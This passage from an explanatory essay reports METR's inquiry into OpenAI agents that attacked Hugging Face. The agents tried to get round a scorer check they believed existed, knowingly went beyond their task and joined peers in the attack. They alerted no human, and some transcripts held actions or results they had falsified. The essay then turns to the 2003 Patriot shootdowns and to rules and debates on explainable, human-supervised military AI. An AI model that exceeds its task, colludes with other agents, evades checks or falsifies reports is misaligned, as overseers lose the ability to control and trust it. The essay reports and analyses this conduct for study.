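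The transcripts revealed a false belief that the agents' actions alone would not have shown. The agents had found a way to get the expected answers, but they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so much of what the agents did was an attempt to get around a check that did not exist. The delivery vehicle with the outdated map made a similar mistake, and in both cases a supervisor who knew about the belief could have corrected it.

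The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved in the way the instructions required. Agents given such a task had no obvious person to tell. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. One of them reasoned that there was "No user" to notify.

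### What the reconstruction leaves uncertain

These motives are other language models' interpretations of what the agents wrote. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent being analysed. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's innocent-looking description of a harmful change was deceptive. METR did not have time to check the motive labels carefully and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it.

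The record was not entirely reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. A supervisor who checks an agent's report against a record should therefore keep the record where the agent can't alter it. The transcripts also lacked some of the agents' activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's account, though METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without a note in the text.

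A list of stated motives also can't show which one the decision depended on. Debrief reran the simulated pilot's decisions under altered conditions, but METR could not do this for its agents because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents. If an agent wrote that it wanted both to learn about the scorer and to help its peers, nobody could test whether it would have joined the attack without one of these aims.

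A motive also does not explain how the agents came to have it. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which may be why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. METR did not pursue this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a full inquiry into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

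## Weapon systems under human supervision: what rules and critics ask of explanations

A soldier who supervises a weapon may have a minute to judge whether it has identified a target correctly, whereas METR's investigators had six days to study why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In 2003, US Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

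### The shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically to identify themselves, but it received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

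The symbol was wrong because the Patriot's computer classified objects by flight path and other characteristics, including a missing reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many kinds found worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

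The Tornado sent no reply because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power. The battery could send only the encrypted signal, Mode 4, because it didn't have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have disabled both modes, so the codes might not have saved the aircraft, but the inquiry listed the missing codes as a contributory factor.

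The Tornado's crew also depended on a machine that did not show that it had failed. They had checked the switches, but the cockpit did not show certain power failures. The crew could have followed procedures for flying without identification equipment only if they had known about the fault.

On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C as it returned to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The article also quotes a description of the soldiers in the Tornado incident as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms, and "to trust the Patriot system".

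### What an explanation could have changed

The Patriot crew knew what the computer had concluded. Suppose they could also have questioned it, and it had answered faithfully from the facts the inquiry later established:

| Question | Faithful answer | What the crew would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this an anti-radiation missile? | Its flight path fits, and it has not replied | Little, and they might have become more confident |
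| Why not a friendly aircraft? | It did not reply in Mode 4, and the battery has no codes for Mode 1 | A reminder that one of the usual checks had not taken place |
| What else fits these criteria? | An aircraft descending to land | A reason to doubt the symbol |
| What if we wait? | The classification may change when the flight path does | A reason to hold fire, at some risk |

Most explanation systems would give the first answer, which is the least useful. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass the battery for every anti-radiation missile, and the criteria fit every missile but only one aircraft in 200. For each missile, the crew would then get six alarms, five of them for aircraft. "It meets all the criteria" would be true all six times. To decide whether to fire, the crew would also need to know how often an object that meets the criteria turns out to be friendly.

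The last answer might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die, and this crew had been trained to engage early.

The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew's contact with headquarters ran through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the surrounding air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. An explanation from the computer could not have given them that picture, because the computer did not have the information.

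### What the US directive requires

US policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of January 2023, contains three requirements for the interface between the weapon and its operators. It must:

- "Be readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform;
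- "Provide transparent feedback on system status";
- "Provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

A separate clause requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that the personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon itself doesn't have to give reasons. The directive also includes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of these, "Traceable", requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

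The directive calls for understandable displays and documents an investigator can read. None of these clauses expressly requires an explanation of why the weapon chose a particular target. The clause on system status might have helped in Kuwait if the Patriot's designers had read it to mean that the display should show which identification codes were missing.

The demand for explainability is fairly recent. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not include explainability in the same list, and called for "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback. In an annotated copy of the directive from the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre attributes the new wording to the spread of opaque deep neural networks after 2012.

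The directive also requires something like a clarification request. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. A drone that loses its target near the edge of its assigned area would have to stop or, if it still had a connection, ask the operator.

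The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a stricter US requirement that does not exist.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review weapons that defend a manned base against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment, as long as an operator supervises them. The interface requirements still apply. Operators of these weapons have the least time to question them, so the displays probably deserve more scrutiny than most.

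### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 wording may not last. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by early September, and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 directive on 16 September.

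The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the new directive must be consistent with this. Controllable here means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when necessary. The memorandum does not mention explanations or traceability. The Pentagon could keep both in the directive without contradicting the memorandum, but the memorandum gives the Pentagon no particular reason to keep them.

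### Other rules and standards

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest so that a human can supervise them and switch them off in time. Under the first ban, the user must be able to explain the weapon's effects before the attack, so records that investigators read afterwards would not be enough. A simple weapon that fires only at incoming missiles over an empty sea might meet this requirement without producing any explanations itself.

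British defence policy of 2022 requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers build in a means of understanding them. A 2024 directive on dependable AI tells defence projects how to apply the policy. The policy covers more than the US interface clauses, because understanding an output takes more than knowing the system's status. But a clear display, good training or written reasons could each count as the means, depending on the system.

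IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard of 2021, is more specific. It covers autonomous systems in general, and it grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The levels for users build up as follows:

1. information about how the system works, with examples of what it will do;
2. interactive training in which users can rehearse with it;
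3. a brief explanation, on request, of what it has just done;
4. an explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation;
5. a continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs.

For investigators, the levels mainly concern what the system records. The standard therefore covers explanations, displays and records, but it doesn't specify which level a weapon should reach. A buyer could reasonably ask for level 2 for a missile battery's crew and a much higher level for investigators, who have more time.

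### The case for reasons

*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) argues that explanations could help people apply the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. In simulated tests, an explanation could show which cues the weapon had relied on, so a commander could judge where it was accurate enough to use. The explanation would not make the weapon better at telling a civilian from a soldier.

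Salmanowitz also suggests that a weapon might give reasons in legal terms, for example that it held fire because too many civilians were nearby. Designers could let it attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard would work only if the explanation were faithful and the criteria were good. The Patriot also relied on criteria, and it misclassified the Tornado because the aircraft met all of them.

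On responsibility, she argues that people, not weapons, have obligations under the law. If officers test a weapon, read its explanations and then decide which tasks to give it, an inquiry can trace a failure to that decision. This is plausible for a fault that the tests revealed. In the Tornado case, responsibility was spread across the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes, a fault in the aircraft and its route planning. The British inquiry established this from wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder, witness statements and information that the US Army shared. A recorded reason for the Patriot's classification would have been useful evidence, but for only one of these factors.

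### The case for training together

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that explainability matters little for many military systems because they contain no AI, or only simple AI that engineers already understand. When a system is opaque, he thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and repair it. Combatants need to know what it will do, which they learn by training with it. A soldier can rely on a dog or a comrade without fully understanding how either thinks. Wood also warns that an explainable weapon may seem safer than it is, making its users less careful.

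Salmanowitz and Wood agree more than they seem to. Most of the benefits Salmanowitz expects from explanations come before the weapon is in use, when testers and commanders decide what it can do, and Wood accepts that explanations help designers find faults. They disagree mainly about the operator during an attack. Salmanowitz expects explanations to help the operator notice early mistakes in the weapon's analysis, while Wood would rather the operator knew from experience when the weapon makes mistakes.

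Time pressure supports Wood's argument. A 40-word explanation takes about ten seconds to read, a sixth of the time the Patriot crew had, and the crew would still have had to check it against other information. In an earlier experiment with a program that proposed plans for unmanned vehicles, a fuller display improved operators' decisions but slowed their responses.

But the Patriot crew had also trained with their machine, and the training had taught them to trust it. Soldiers learn to predict a weapon's mistakes only if they see some, and the most dangerous ones may be too rare to occur in an exercise. A software update can change the weapon's behaviour and make part of that experience obsolete. Training would have to include staged false alarms, such as a friendly aircraft with faulty identification equipment, and the crew would have to repeat the training after major updates.

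Such training could also help a crew understand a short warning. "No Mode 1 codes" takes a second to read, and a crew that had seen friendly aircraft cause false alarms would know what it implied. The warning gives the crew a reason to doubt the classification, although it does not explain the whole decision.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

Wood's warning about false confidence is testable. The experiments with the scouting robot make it possible to estimate how often people followed its good and its bad advice. Let F be the share of recommendations that people followed, C the share of correct decisions, and W the share of recommendations that were wrong. A decision is correct if the person follows good advice or rejects bad advice, so the share of all decisions in which people followed bad advice is

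(F − C + W) / 2.

For people who saw no explanation, this is (0.742 − 0.719 + 0.167) / 2 = 0.095. Since 16.7% of the recommendations were wrong, they followed about 57% of the bad ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives these estimates:

| Explanation | Bad advice followed | Good advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78% |
| Two sensors | 59% | 81% |
| Three sensors | 34% | 91% |
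| Confidence level | 28% | 96% |

The military students in the later experiment seem to have followed almost all of the robot's bad advice when it gave no confidence level, and about a third when it did. These are rough estimates based on group averages, and they assume that everyone received the same share of bad advice.

Only explanations that reflected conflicts between the robot's camera and microphone reduced over-reliance. An explanation of the Patriot's classification would have resembled the two-sensor version, because the flight path and the missing reply both pointed to a missile.

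But in one experiment with the convoy program RoboLeader, complacency-prone operators made worse decisions when the program gave reasons. Wood's warning therefore seems right for some people and some explanations, but not in general.

These programs also used short prepared sentences. A language model can write fluent justifications for both good and bad advice, so its wording would not necessarily warn the reader as the robot's falling confidence did. A test relevant to targeting would have officers review recommendations under a time limit, some of them wrong but all with equally fluent justifications, and count how many of the wrong ones the officers approved.

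### Checking an AI's targets in 2026

Much of the current debate concerns software that recommends targets to people. The directive might not cover all such software. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that point out possible targets to an operator, but excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A program that gives headquarters a list of targets for ordinary missiles could be either covered or excluded.

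The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions, but the future will bring "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the speed of warfare may then require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges that AI can process intelligence far faster than people can, but includes a warning against relying too much on its output without human oversight.

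The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Anthropic, whose AI tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force.

On 16 September, witnesses told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that human approval may not be enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. Oliverio reports that Mysyshyn doubted someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. In Ukraine, Mysyshyn said, AI had shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. The person who makes the final decision often lacks the information,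 time or ability to challenge the system.

The Patriot crew had an approval button in this sense. They had a minute to use it, little information beyond what the machine displayed, and training that discouraged them from challenging the machine.

Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, says the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer checking all of them without a break would have had about 86 seconds per target. Ten officers sharing the work around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target. The number of people assigned to check recommendations may therefore matter more than how well the software explains them.

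Officers also need something to check a recommendation against, because a written justification from the program that chose the target would repeat any error in its data. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. A strike in the Iranian city of Minab hit an elementary school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV does not say that AI had a part in choosing that target, but such a comparison might flag a school next to a base. It would give officers a second source of evidence, as the microphone did for people working with the scouting robot.

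### The negotiations in Geneva

Diplomats worked on a draft agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva in early September. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations got several safeguards removed on the last day. The draft no longer requires that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, or that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably".

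The first deletion removes the check that Mysyshyn considered too weak by itself. The second also affects Wood's alternative, because soldiers can't learn to anticipate a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Armed forces can still require both in their own rules, and the US memorandum of June calls for reliability.

The talks are advisory for now. Главком reports that the delegations were due to return to Geneva in November to decide whether to seek a formal mandate or a treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could lead to more civilian casualties and less accountability. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at the Red Cross, pointed out that treaties have already changed how states use chemical and biological weapons and anti-personnel mines.
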